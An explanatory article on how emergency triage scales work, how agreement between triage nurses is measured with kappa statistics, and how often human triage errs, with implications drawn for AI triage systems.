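# What research on the reliability of emergency triage implies for AI triage agents

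## What does triage decide, and which parts could an AI agent take over?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice began with wounded soldiers in the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s. American hospitals adopted it after the 1950s, when doctors stopped making house calls and people with minor complaints began to fill emergency departments in the evenings and at weekends. Today a nurse usually triages patients soon after they arrive and, on most modern scales, gives each a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), which determines who sees a doctor first. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), so even a small flaw in triage affects many people.

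Software can now do some of this work. An AI triage agent gathers or reads a patient's information and proposes or assigns a triage level. The committee in charge of Canada's national triage scale plans to explore AI support for triage decisions during 2026 and 2027, according to the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians' *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report*. A triage nurse does several quite different jobs within a few minutes, and how much an agent could take over depends on the job.

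### From the door to the waiting room

Before anyone speaks, the nurse watches how the patient walks, sits down and looks at her. If someone is plainly in danger, she stops there and sends them to a treatment room. She asks everyone else an open question, such as what brought them in today. The answer is the chief complaint, the main reason for the visit. She then asks when the problem started, what other symptoms came with it, and about past illnesses, medicines and allergies. She counts breaths, takes the pulse and measures oxygen in the blood, adding blood pressure and temperature where they help. After these steps, she assigns a triage level and decides where the patient should go.

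The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) describes roughly this sequence and sets a target of two to five minutes for most assessments. An older triage handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that nurses at one large centre met the same target only 22 percent of the time. Some busy departments therefore split the job, with one experienced nurse who hears the complaint, looks the patient over from across the room and decides whether the patient can safely wait for the full assessment.

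The patient then joins a queue and can get worse while waiting. Southern Health's *Triage and Emergency Department Record Guidelines for Completion*, from a Canadian health authority, instruct nurses to reassess people in the waiting room at intervals that depend on their triage level. The rules for changing a level differ between countries. The Emergency Nurses Association allows a level to be raised but not lowered, and only if the patient's condition has changed and no doctor or other provider has seen them yet. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026) describes the Danish national system, which also schedules reassessments but lets clinicians lower a patient's level.

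A triage level expresses urgency, which people easily confuse with severity. *Emergency department triage revisited* (FitzGerald, Jelinek et al., 2010) gives the example of a dislocated joint, which is urgent but not a severe illness, whereas terminal cancer is severe but may not be urgent. An early Australian scale, from Ipswich in Queensland, consisted of a single question: should a doctor see this patient within seconds, minutes, an hour, hours or days? The "days" answer was later dropped because the physicians' college did not want to seem to approve of such long waits. A level also doesn't predict how the visit will end. Someone unconscious from low blood sugar is a level 1 but may well go home the same day.

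### The Emergency Severity Index, decision by decision

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is the usual five-level triage scale in the United States. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns it, says 94 percent of US emergency departments use it, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of over 70 percent. The nurse works through four decisions in order, stopping early if either of the first two determines the patient's level.

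Mrs. Doyle, an invented patient aged 58, walks in at seven in the evening and says that urinating has burned since yesterday. She takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for her blood pressure.

**Decision A: does she need a life-saving intervention now?** Life-saving interventions are treatments such as help with breathing, defibrillation or large amounts of intravenous fluid. Urgent tests do not count, so needing a brain scan for a possible stroke does not make a stable patient level 1. Mrs. Doyle is talking and breathing normally, so she does not need a life-saving intervention now.

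**Decision B: is this a high-risk situation?** If so, the nurse assigns level 2. The nurse looks for a condition that could quickly deteriorate, new confusion, and severe pain or distress. The handbook gives many examples (fever during chemotherapy, a possible ectopic pregnancy, active suicidal intent) but no formula. The nurse should consider level 2 for a pain score of 7 out of 10 or higher, but the score doesn't require it. A patient with an injured limb and intact circulation can report 10 out of 10 and still wait, with ice and a painkiller, but a patient in a sickle cell crisis should not wait.

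Mrs. Doyle's triage level depends on what the nurse asks next. Burning alone does not make a 58-year-old high-risk, but the handbook places burning with back pain, chills and shivering at level 2 because the combination may mean that an infection is turning into sepsis. Suppose Mrs. Doyle had a shaking chill this afternoon and her back aches, but she has mentioned neither because she put them down to a cold. If the nurse asks about these symptoms, Mrs. Doyle is a level 2 and the algorithm ends there.

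**Decision C: how many resources will the patient need?** A nurse who reaches this step predicts what the department will do before it can discharge or admit the patient. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. The nurse counts types of resource, so any number of blood and urine tests count as one, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and a physical examination don't count. Mrs. Doyle needs urine tests, which count as one resource, and probably a prescription, which doesn't count, so she is level 4.

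This step partly involves predicting doctors' habits. The Emergency Nurses Association says a patient should need the same resources in any hospital, but according to a footnote in its handbook, a sore throat is a level 4 in departments that routinely take throat cultures and a level 5 in those that don't.

**Decision D: are her vital signs in the danger zone?** For adults, the limits are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92 percent. If a reading crosses a limit, the nurse must reconsider the patient's level but doesn't have to upgrade it. In one of the handbook's cases, a patient with a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal readings stays at level 3. Mrs. Doyle's pulse is 94, her breathing rate is 20 and her oxygen saturation is 97 percent, all within the limits. But her beta blocker is holding her pulse down, and the handbook warns that medication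 can make a reading look normal in this way. Unless the nurse knows she takes it, Mrs. Doyle stays at level 4 and waits behind every level 3 patient in the room.

So the same woman can receive a level 2 or a level 4 without any error in counting or arithmetic, depending on two or three questions.

### How the other scales differ

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales all descend from the Ipswich scale, according to FitzGerald and colleagues. On the Australasian scale, the nurse matches the patient against clinical descriptions for each level, and the most urgent feature determines the level. On the Canadian scale, the nurse picks the complaint from a standard list, then adjusts the level using modifiers such as vital signs, pain and how an injury happened. *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines* (Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues,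 2017) dates this structure to 2004. The Manchester system, common in Europe, has 52 complaint-based pathways, each of which sorts patients by six key features such as pain, bleeding and level of consciousness, according to a 2008 summary in NEJM Clinician. South Korea adapted the Canadian scale for nationwide use, with separate criteria for children and adults, and has had a version for ambulance crews since February 2024, according to *Prognostic Performance of the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale* (2026). *Agreement between EMS provider-assigned prehospital triage and initial emergency department triage* (2026) compares the levels assigned by ambulance crews with those assigned by the hospital.

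Three of these scales tie each level to a target for how long the patient may wait. The ESI sets no times at all.

| Level | Australasian | Canadian | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | immediate | immediate | immediate |
| 2 | 10 min | 15 min | 10 min |
| 3 | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| 4 | 60 min | 60 min | 120 min |
| 5 | 120 min | 120 min | 240 min |

Level 3 therefore sets a different target waiting time in Manchester than in Toronto, and in Chicago it mostly describes the tests and treatments a patient is expected to need. If an AI system is trained on levels from one scale and installed in a hospital that uses another, the meaning of its output changes.

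### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants. Overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Mistriage covers both.

Undertriage harms the patient who is undertriaged. Mrs. Doyle, at level 4, sits in a chair while an infection spreads. Sax and colleagues link undertriage, with sepsis, injuries and heart attacks among their examples, to delayed care and to more illness and death. Overtriage does very little harm to the overtriaged patient and may even benefit them, but it can harm others by taking up a bed or a doctor that someone else may need more. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care lists a bad outcome for other waiting patients as the risk of assigning too high a level.

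This makes undertriage easier to notice than overtriage. A hospital can usually identify an undertriaged patient, but it can rarely identify someone who waited longer because the patients ahead of him were overtriaged. Scale designers have mostly accepted overtriage in order to miss fewer sick people. Bullard and colleagues describe the Canadian levels as highly sensitive but not specific, and say that many patients at levels 2 and 3 would come to no harm if they waited past their targets. There is a limit to how much overtriage is acceptable, because a nurse or a machine that put everyone at level 2 would undertriage almost nobody but would no longer be sorting patients by urgency.

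Both terms also assume that a right level exists. FitzGerald and colleagues think there is probably no "correct" answer for an individual patient, and that researchers have to choose a reference standard to stand in for the truth. This can be an answer key, a panel of experts, or what later happened to the patient. An error rate always depends on that choice, whether it is for nurses or software.

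### Four kinds of AI triage system

People use "AI triage" for at least four things, and they take over different parts of the nurse's work.

| System | Input | Output | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | recorded data: age, vital signs, complaint code, sometimes past visits and prescriptions | a probability of some outcome, or a level derived from it | the triage nurse, who has met the patient |
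| Note reader | the text of a finished triage note | a level, often with reasons in words | the nurse who wrote the note, or a later reviewer |
| Interviewing agent | the patient's answers to questions that the agent chose, sometimes with vital signs | a summary and a proposed or assigned level | a nurse, if the hospital has one check before the level takes effect |
| Pre-arrival adviser | whatever the patient types or says at home | advice on where to seek care, and how soon | the patient |

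A risk score is a statistical model, fitted to past visits, that uses a new patient's data to estimate, say, the probability of intensive care within a day. Somebody then has to choose the cut-offs that turn probabilities into triage levels, and that choice sets the balance between undertriage and overtriage. Mrs. Doyle's data would include an unremarkable pulse and no chills, because nobody recorded any. If the hospital feeds in pharmacy records, however, the data would also include the beta blocker, even though the nurse never asked about it. Recomputing a score when new vital signs come in takes almost no computation, so risk scores are best suited to the waiting room. *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment* (2026) concerns this use in hospitals with few resources.

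A note reader is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It takes over only the last step, going from the information to the level. If the note on Mrs. Doyle reads "burning on urination since yesterday, otherwise well", the model cannot recover what the nurse left out, and a level 4 would be reasonable given what the note contains. Some systems that process clinical language predict something other than the nurse's level. *A pediatric emergency prediction model using natural language process* (2025) sorts children's visits into emergency and non-emergency, according to whether the child went on to receive emergency treatment. Because its target is the treatment, such a system can be right when it disagrees with the nurse.

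The interviewing agent takes over the questioning, which decided Mrs. Doyle's case. It could ask every patient with urinary symptoms about chills, back pain and medicines. But it can't judge how a patient looks unless it has a camera and can interpret the images. Nurses already face a milder form of this problem. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care warns them that triage through a window limits the physical measurements they can take, and that by telephone they can neither take measurements nor see the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association goes further, saying that nobody should assign an ESI level without an assessment that includes a full set of vital signs, unless the patient is in extremis. An agent that only talks can't meet that rule without a person or device to take the readings.

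A nurse who disagrees with a risk score can compare it with her own impression of the patient, but when she checks an interviewing agent from her desk, she has only the agent's summary. If the agent never asked about chills, the summary won't mention them, and the triage level it assigned will look consistent with the evidence she has. She can meaningfully overrule the agent only if she also sees the patient, or at least the whole conversation.

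The pre-arrival adviser decides whether a patient should come to the emergency department at all, which the triage scales were never built to do. Bullard and colleagues object to hospitals using the Canadian levels to turn people away, and their reasons also apply here. As many as 10 percent of level 4 patients and 4 percent of level 5 patients are admitted to hospital. They also cite a study in which 6.3 percent of emergency patients turned out, at discharge, to have had something a family doctor could have treated, but 88 percent of all patients had arrived with the same complaints as that group. A complaint by itself therefore separates the two groups very poorly, and the adviser has only the complaint and some typed answers. Its undertriage is also the hardest to catch, because a patient told by an app to see her own doctor on Monday isn't in the waiting room, where a nurse might notice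 her shivering an hour later.

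## How is agreement between triage nurses measured, and how high is it?

Mrs. Doyle's triage level could depend on which nurse she met. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same patient the same level, whether or not that level is right. Researchers measure it by having two or more people triage the same patients independently. *Reliability and validity of a new five-level triage instrument* (2000) explains that the ESI was developed partly because three-level triage, which it was meant to replace, had poor reproducibility.

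The percentage of patients on whom raters agree is a simple measure of agreement, but it can be high even when they agree on very little that matters.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Suppose two nurses see the same 100 patients and call each one urgent or not urgent. Each nurse calls 10 patients urgent, but only 5 patients are in both groups. They also agree that 85 patients are not urgent, so they agree on 90 of the 100. But they agree on only a third of the 15 patients that at least one of them called urgent.

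Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each nurse had picked her 10 urgent patients at random, the probability that both would call a given patient urgent would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the probability that both would call the patient not urgent would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means the nurses agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on every patient.

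If the same two nurses worked in a department where half the patients are urgent, each might call 50 patients urgent and they might still disagree about 10. Chance agreement would fall to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.80, although the nurses would disagree exactly as often as before. The rise partly reflects a real improvement, because they would agree on 45 of the 55 patients whom either nurse considers urgent, compared with 5 of 15 in the first department. But a difference in kappa between two hospitals may come from the patients and not from the nurses.

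Researchers usually describe a kappa value with a word. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, use a common set of labels in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. These labels appear throughout the triage literature, often with no mention of which version of kappa was used.

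### Partial credit for near misses

On a five-level scale, plain kappa treats a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 the same as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two ratings are close. Most triage studies use quadratic weights, which give a credit of 1 − (difference in levels)² / 16. Linear weights are stricter and give a credit of 1 − (difference in levels) / 4.

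| Levels apart | Quadratic credit | Linear credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

So if one nurse chooses level 2 and the other level 3, they get 94 percent of full credit. On the Canadian scale, the target wait is 15 minutes for level 2 and 30 minutes for level 3.

Chance agreement earns partial credit too, so the 0.94 doesn't pass straight into the final figure. A little algebra turns the quadratic version into something easier to think about:

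quadratic kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Because the differences are squared, a few large ones can lower kappa considerably. Grafstein, Innes and colleagues (2003), in *Inter-rater reliability of a computerized presenting-complaint–linked triage system*, had pairs of nurses in Vancouver triage 266 real patients. The nurses chose the same level for 196 patients, were one level apart on 53, two levels apart on 14 and three levels apart on 3. Squared, the one-level differences add up to 53 and the three-level differences add up to 27, so the 3 patients with the largest differences lower kappa about half as much as the 53 patients with one-level differences.

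The choice of weights can change how high agreement appears for the same set of ratings. In *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014), nurses triaged written cases after a training course, and their levels matched the answers in the ESI manual 77.5 percent of the time. Unweighted kappa was 0.72, linearly weighted kappa 0.84 and quadratically weighted kappa 0.92, so the same answers showed "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement depending on the formula. *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) proved that the quadratic figure is always higher when raters never differ by more than one category. Triage ratings come close to meeting this condition. The Vancouver nurses were within one level of each other for 94 percent of patients.

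Both standard schemes also give the same credit whether the second nurse chose a more or less urgent level. Van der Wulp and van Stel (2009), in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, compared triage systems using weights that reflect how serious the mistriage is, and found that these weights lowered reported reliability. In a Utrecht doctoral thesis, *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, van der Wulp argues that the existing weights give too much credit for mistriage and describes the drop under the new "triage-weighted" kappa as substantial. For the Belgian nurses, this version gave 0.79 instead of 0.92. The lower figure is more consistent with their handling of level 2 cases, the high-risk patients. They got 37.8 percent of those wrong, nearly always by undertriage.

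### How the mix of patients changes the result

Most emergency patients fall in the middle of the scale. In one month of visits to a Canadian community hospital, 85 percent of patients were level 3 or 4 and only four of 2,838 were level 1 (Howlett and Atkinson, 2012, *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*). Researchers who write cases for a study tend to spread them more evenly.

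This table shows the effect for two hypothetical nurses who choose the same level for 75 percent of patients and are one level apart on the rest. Only the mix of patients changes from row to row. The last row assumes 10 percent of patients at level 2, 70 percent at level 3, 15 percent at level 4 and 5 percent at level 5.

| Patients | Plain kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|
| one fifth at each level | 0.69 | 0.94 |
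| the Canadian community hospital's mix | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 70 percent at level 3 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Plain kappa falls when two nurses both use level 3 most of the time, because they will often agree by chance. Quadratic kappa also falls when nearly every patient is rated 3 or 4, because even random ratings would then be close together, and a one-level disagreement is large compared with the disagreement expected by chance.

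Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, a letter about a Saudi study of the Canadian scale, argues for the opposite bias: weighted kappa comes out too high in a department with few critically ill and few non-urgent patients, because it penalises extreme disagreements most and such a department offers few chances for them. Rare patients do contribute few large errors, but their scarcity also reduces the disagreement expected by chance, which the errors are divided by. In the table, this second effect is clearly larger. In a real department, which effect is larger depends on how often nurses disagree by two or more levels.

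Grafstein and colleagues compare their result with an earlier Canadian study, in which 10 nurses and 10 doctors triaged written cases. Those raters agreed exactly only 54 percent of the time but had a weighted kappa of 0.80. The Vancouver nurses, who triaged real patients, agreed exactly 74 percent of the time but had a quadratic kappa of 0.75. Judged by kappa alone, the first group would seem more consistent. Grafstein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the written cases being spread evenly across the triage levels, and add that raters agree more easily about levels 1 and 5 than about levels 3 and 4. A real waiting room has more of the patients who are hard to place, and kappa also penalizes disagreements about them more heavily.

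A kappa labelled "unweighted" may still be adjusted for prevalence, as the Vancouver study's figure of 0.66 is. With the study's actual mix of patients, ordinary Cohen's kappa would be about 0.63. The gap is small here, but it would be much larger in a department where one level dominates. Van der Wulp proposes showing each kappa with the lowest and highest values that the data allow, and comparing triage systems only after giving them the same correction for chance. It would be simpler to print the full table of who gave which level, so that readers could calculate any version of kappa themselves. Most of the paediatric studies that Ebrahimi and colleagues reviewed didn't do this.

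### "Almost perfect" agreement, looked at again

Worster, Gilboy and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*, reported some of the highest agreement in the field. They randomly assigned ten Canadian triage nurses to two groups of five. One group had three hours of training in the ESI, which was new to them, and the other had three hours of refresher training in the Canadian scale. Each nurse then triaged 200 written cases drawn from local patients. Quadratic kappa was 0.89 for the ESI group and 0.91 for the Canadian-scale group.

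Ten years later, Yarnold (2014) reanalyzed the same ratings for each pair of nurses separately in *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*. With the Canadian scale, the ten pairs chose the same level for 37.0 to 52.5 percent of cases, with an average of 47 percent. Four of the ten ESI pairs agreed on 58 to 62 percent of cases. For the other six, Yarnold's model of straightforward agreement didn't fit the data.

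Yarnold concluded that the earlier estimates were "untenable" and that reliability on both scales was moderate. This conclusion calls for some caution, because the statistic is Yarnold's own and the paper appeared in a journal published by the company where Yarnold works. But the percentages of exact agreement don't depend on the new statistic, and they show that two experienced nurses who had just taken a refresher course chose different levels more often than not when they read identical text.

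The two analyses are hard to reconcile. If two nurses differ on 53 percent of cases, their average squared difference is at least 0.53. Even with cases spread evenly over all five levels, quadratic kappa could then be at most about 0.87. The reported 0.91 may be closer to the reliability of five nurses' combined ratings, which would vary less than any one nurse's. Worster and colleagues, however, present it as ordinary agreement between observers.

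Yarnold also found that two of the five ESI nurses separated level 1 from level 2 differently from the other three. Only one of the 200 cases was a level 1 patient, so the study was a poor test of that boundary. Worster and colleagues defend including so few by arguing that even a lay person can recognise a level 1 patient, so more of them would only have raised kappa.

### What the pooled studies show

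Several reviews have combined the results of many reliability studies into one figure. The table gives the pooled value for the ESI in patients of all ages, the equivalent for the Manchester system (Mirhaghi, Mazlom and colleagues, 2017, *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)*), and the results for children from Ebrahimi and colleagues. The four rows for individual scales in children use only studies that reported weighted kappa.

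| Scale and patients | Studies | Pooled figure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI, all ages | 19 | 0.791 | 0.787–0.795 |
| Manchester, all ages | 7 | 0.751 | 0.677–0.810 |
| Four scales together, children | 13 | 0.727 | 0.650–0.790 |
| ESI, children | 3 | 0.810 | 0.711–0.877 |
| Manchester, children | 1 | 0.755 | 0.522–0.883 |
| Canadian, children | 3 | 0.571 | 0.372–0.720 |
| Australasian, children | 1 | 0.250 | 0.202–0.297 |

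Most of these figures fall in the range labelled "substantial", which the reviewers generally call acceptable. The table can't support a ranking of the scales, even though the ESI scores highest and the Australasian scale much lower.

The Australasian figure comes from one study, in which 167 nurses each triaged nine written cases about children. Its narrow interval was calculated as if the 1,503 ratings were independent, but they all concern the same nine cases. If two or three of those cases were unusually ambiguous, the result would be low however many nurses took part. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added the studies that reported plain kappa, the figure rose to 0.309 and its interval widened to between 0.113 and 0.482.

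The ESI results also have weaknesses. Among studies of children that reported plain kappa, adding two later studies raised the ESI's pooled figure from 0.672 to 0.787. The interval for all ages also looks too narrow. Reviewers can pool studies on the assumption that they all measure one true value (a fixed-effect model) or allow the true value to differ from place to place (a random-effects model). Ebrahimi and colleagues did both. The fixed-effect interval ran from 0.671 to 0.683, and the random-effects interval, from 0.648 to 0.784, was more than ten times as wide. The random-effects interval is more believable because sampling error could not explain 99 percent of the variation between the paediatric results. The all-ages ESI interval is about as narrow as a fixed-effect result, so it is a poor guide to the range a nurse manager can expect in her own department.

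An older systematic review, *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, gave a much less favorable assessment, rating the evidence on reliability "insufficient" for the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales. The reviewers found 11 reliability studies that met their criteria, excluded one because too many participants had dropped out, and rated nine of the remaining ten as low quality, usually because they poorly described how the researchers had chosen patients and nurses. Kappas for the Canadian scale alone ranged from 0.20 to 0.84 across five studies. Later meta-analyses include more studies, but pooling results doesn't correct design flaws in the older ones.

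### Written cases and live patients

Researchers use written cases because dozens of nurses can triage the same one, which is impractical with a real patient. Two studies of children's triage used both written cases and real patients, and found lower agreement on the real patients. In *Reliability and validity of the emergency severity index for pediatric triage* (2009), 155 nurses at five hospitals had a weighted kappa of 0.77 on 40 written cases. The weighted kappa was 0.57 when a triage nurse and a research nurse independently rated 498 real patients. In *Repeatability of the Manchester triage system for children*, Van Veen, Teunen-van Der Walle and colleagues (2010) reported 0.83 on written cases and 0.65 for 198 children whom two raters triaged at the same time.

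Some or all of the drop in kappa from written cases to real patients could occur because written cases cover the scale more evenly than a real waiting room does, and not because nurses are less consistent with real patients. The two drops, 0.20 and 0.18, are about as large as the one in the table of invented nurses above, where quadratic kappa fell from 0.94 to 0.76 only because the patients changed. Reporting the percentage of exact agreement next to each kappa would help to separate the two explanations.

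Other comparisons found higher agreement with live patients. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Worster and others that found agreement of about 0.9 with live patients and 0.76 on paper. Pishbin, Ebrahimi and Mirhaghi (2019), in *Do physicians and nurses agree on triage levels in the emergency department?*, pooled 12 studies of doctors and nurses and also found higher agreement on live cases. In the paediatric meta-analysis, agreement was nearly the same for live patients (0.709) and written cases (0.740), with widely overlapping intervals. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues mistakenly list van Veen's 198 live children as written cases, and counting their result of 0.65 as live would widen the gap a little. Overall, the evidence doesn't show that either method reliably gives higher agreement.

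Nurses could agree either less or more on written cases than on live patients. They could agree less because a written case leaves out the patient's face, voice and way of moving, and these clues might help two nurses reach the same decision. *The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria* criticises written cases for this omission, and reports "almost perfect" weighted agreement between a nurse and a specially certified expert on live patients. But nurses could also agree more on written cases, because someone has already decided which questions to ask, which removes one of the main sources of disagreement. Every nurse who reads a case about Mrs. Doyle gets the same information about her chills.

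Some live studies share this problem. In Vancouver, the second nurse listened to the interview from a separate terminal but could not question the patient, so if the first nurse never asked about chills, the second couldn't find out about them either. This setup tests whether two nurses draw the same conclusion from one interview, and it leaves out the disagreement that would arise from separate interviews. Two other features probably raised agreement. The second nurse was usually free only when the department had enough staff, typically between noon and six in the evening, and the software gave each complaint a preferred starting level, such as level 3 for abdominal pain. The 74 percent exact agreement may therefore be higher than the same hospital would reach on a busy night with two separate interviews.

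Having a second nurse reassess the patient is a harder test of agreement. The largest live study in the paediatric review covered 1,464 children at nine Canadian hospitals. After the emergency nurse had triaged each child, a research nurse who didn't know the assigned level triaged the child again, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Weighted kappa was 0.74 and unweighted kappa was 0.59. The study excluded children who needed immediate resuscitation, who would have been the easiest to agree about.

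All these nurses knew that somebody was checking them. Howlett and Atkinson avoided that by having a specially trained nurse re-triage ordinary charts afterward, without seeing the original level. In the first month they studied, weighted kappa was 0.60 and plain kappa 0.48. Over the following year, about a quarter of the triage staff changed and everyone attended a one-day course. When the researchers then repeated the exercise, weighted kappa was again 0.60 and plain kappa was 0.49. The reviewer had only the charts to go by, and 45 percent of them in the first month studied and 50 percent in the second lacked information that the Canadian guidelines require for choosing a level. Nurses recorded a pain score for only 43 percent of the patients who should have had one in the first month, and 31 percent in the second. Howlett and Atkinson consider these gaps a bigger problem than the inconsistent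 levels. That seems right, because two people working from an incomplete record are partly guessing.

### Nurses, doctors and experts

Measured agreement also varies with whom the nurse is compared with. In the studies of children that used weighted kappa, agreement was 0.747 between nurses and 0.659 between nurses and experts. For the Manchester system in patients of all ages, however, Mirhaghi and colleagues found higher agreement between nurses and experts than between nurses. Agreement between doctors and nurses was 0.756 in the 12 studies that Pishbin and colleagues pooled, with an interval from 0.659 to 0.828. The intervals for these pairings overlap so much that none stands out. Agreement between doctors and experts was 0.840 in children, but this figure came from a single study, and Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the experts running such research pick doctors who resemble themselves.

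Comparing kappas can mislead because kappa depends on how ratings are spread across the triage levels, as well as on how often raters agree. *Emergency Severity index* (Mirhaghi, 2015) reports on the ESI in an Iranian department. Nurses agreed 79 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, while experts agreed 85 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. The experts look far more consistent by kappa but only slightly more so by percentage. If both kappas are unweighted, the formula implies chance agreement of about 54 percent for the nurses and 21 percent for the experts. The experts' ratings must then have been spread much more evenly over the five levels, which explains most of the gap in kappa.

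Nurses are not fully consistent with themselves either. *How reliable is emergency department triage?* (Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues, 1999) reports a study in which emergency staff triaged patients in five scripted, in-person encounters, then repeated them within six weeks. Only four of the twelve nurses who completed both rounds gave all five patients the same level twice. That is about the share expected if a nurse has an 80 percent chance of repeating any one rating. The coefficient for agreement between the two rounds was 0.757, close to the pooled figures for agreement between different nurses. Twelve nurses and five cases are too few for a firm estimate, but some of the disagreement between two nurses probably comes from each nurse's own inconsistency.

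### Agreement on the wrong level

If every patient has one right level, disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate, because whenever two nurses choose different levels, at least one of them is wrong. The Vancouver nurses disagreed on 26 percent of patients, so their error rates average at least 13 percent. For the nurses in Yarnold's reanalysis who used the Canadian scale, the minimum is more than a quarter. Worster and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition because there is little point in asking whether a scale measures the right thing until different people get similar answers from it.

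High agreement, however, puts no upper limit on error, because nurses can make the same mistake. Suppose two nurses both see Mrs. Doyle's normal pulse, don't know about her beta blocker and don't ask about chills. If both wrongly choose level 4, a reliability study counts that as agreement. Anything that makes nurses behave more alike will raise kappa, including a shared bad habit or a default level in the software that is wrong for some patients. An AI agent that gives identical answers every time can also be consistently wrong. The article *Challenges in the validation of triage systems at emergency departments* argues that triage research should move from consensus to testing decisions against a reference standard, as researchers already do for diagnostic tests. The Belgian results support this, because the nurses mostly erred in the same direction on the level 2 cases, and two who undertriaged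 the same patient by one level would have counted as agreeing perfectly.

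## How often is human triage wrong?

How often nurses seem to be wrong depends heavily on the reference standard. Nurses undertriaged about twice as often as they overtriaged when researchers scored them on written cases with an official answer key. But when researchers judged real visits by what happened afterward, nurses overtriaged almost nine times as often as they undertriaged.

### Nurses against an answer key

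In *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, by Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), 87 ESI-trained nurses from Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States triaged 25 standard teaching cases published by AHRQ. The levels they assigned matched the answer key 59.2 percent of the time. Smith (2018), in *ESI*, a summary for emergency doctors, reports 27.6 percent undertriage and 13.2 percent overtriage. The nurses did best on cases of medium urgency (76.4 percent correct) and worst on the most urgent ones (44.1 percent). They got fewer than half of the children's cases right. Experienced nurses did no better than newer ones.

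One of the study's authors owned a start-up with a tool for making triage more reliable, which is a reason to look for the same result elsewhere. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues had already found it in *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (2015). They gave 69 nurses in four Swiss hospitals 30 translated cases from the ESI handbook, along with a printed copy of the algorithm. The nurses triaged 59.6 percent of the cases correctly, undertriaged 26.8 percent and overtriaged 13.6 percent. They undertriaged 57 percent of the level 1 cases and 50 percent of the level 2 cases. At levels 3 and 4 they were right at least 70 percent of the time, and their errors included both undertriage and overtriage. Of the nurses, 85.5 percent felt confident about their everyday triage decisions.

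Some of the errors are due to the answer key. Only one of the 69 nurses gave the official answer, level 1, for a feverish patient with chronic lung disease and shortness of breath. Jordi and colleagues doubt that this patient, or an intoxicated one who was breathing too little, clearly needed an immediate life-saving intervention. But leaving out both cases would raise accuracy only to about 63 percent, and undertriage (22 percent) would still exceed overtriage (15 percent).

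### Five million visits judged afterward

Sax and colleagues wanted a measure that a computer could apply to every visit. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses listed treatments and events that appear in electronic records, then sorted them into four categories by how critical they were. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate items over several rounds until their views converge. The top category contains life-saving interventions performed within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator. The second contains the same interventions performed later, plus ventilation through a mask and certain urgent drugs. The table lists both categories as "critical". The program combined these categories with a count of the resources each patient used.

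| Nurse's level | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | a life-saving intervention within an hour | fewer than two resources |
| 3 | any critical intervention | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | two or more resources, any listed intervention, or admission | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, any listed intervention, or admission | (not possible) |

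Clinicians then checked the program against more than 400 patient records, revising the rules until it captured over 95 percent of events correctly and reviewers agreed with over 90 percent of its classifications. Random pairs of clinicians then reviewed 200 records without seeing the classifications, and agreement was 96 percent. The remaining disagreements involved things that are poorly recorded, such as pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems. This is a good result, but the reviewers were the same eight people who had written the definitions. It shows that the program does what its designers intended, but other clinicians might define mistriage differently.

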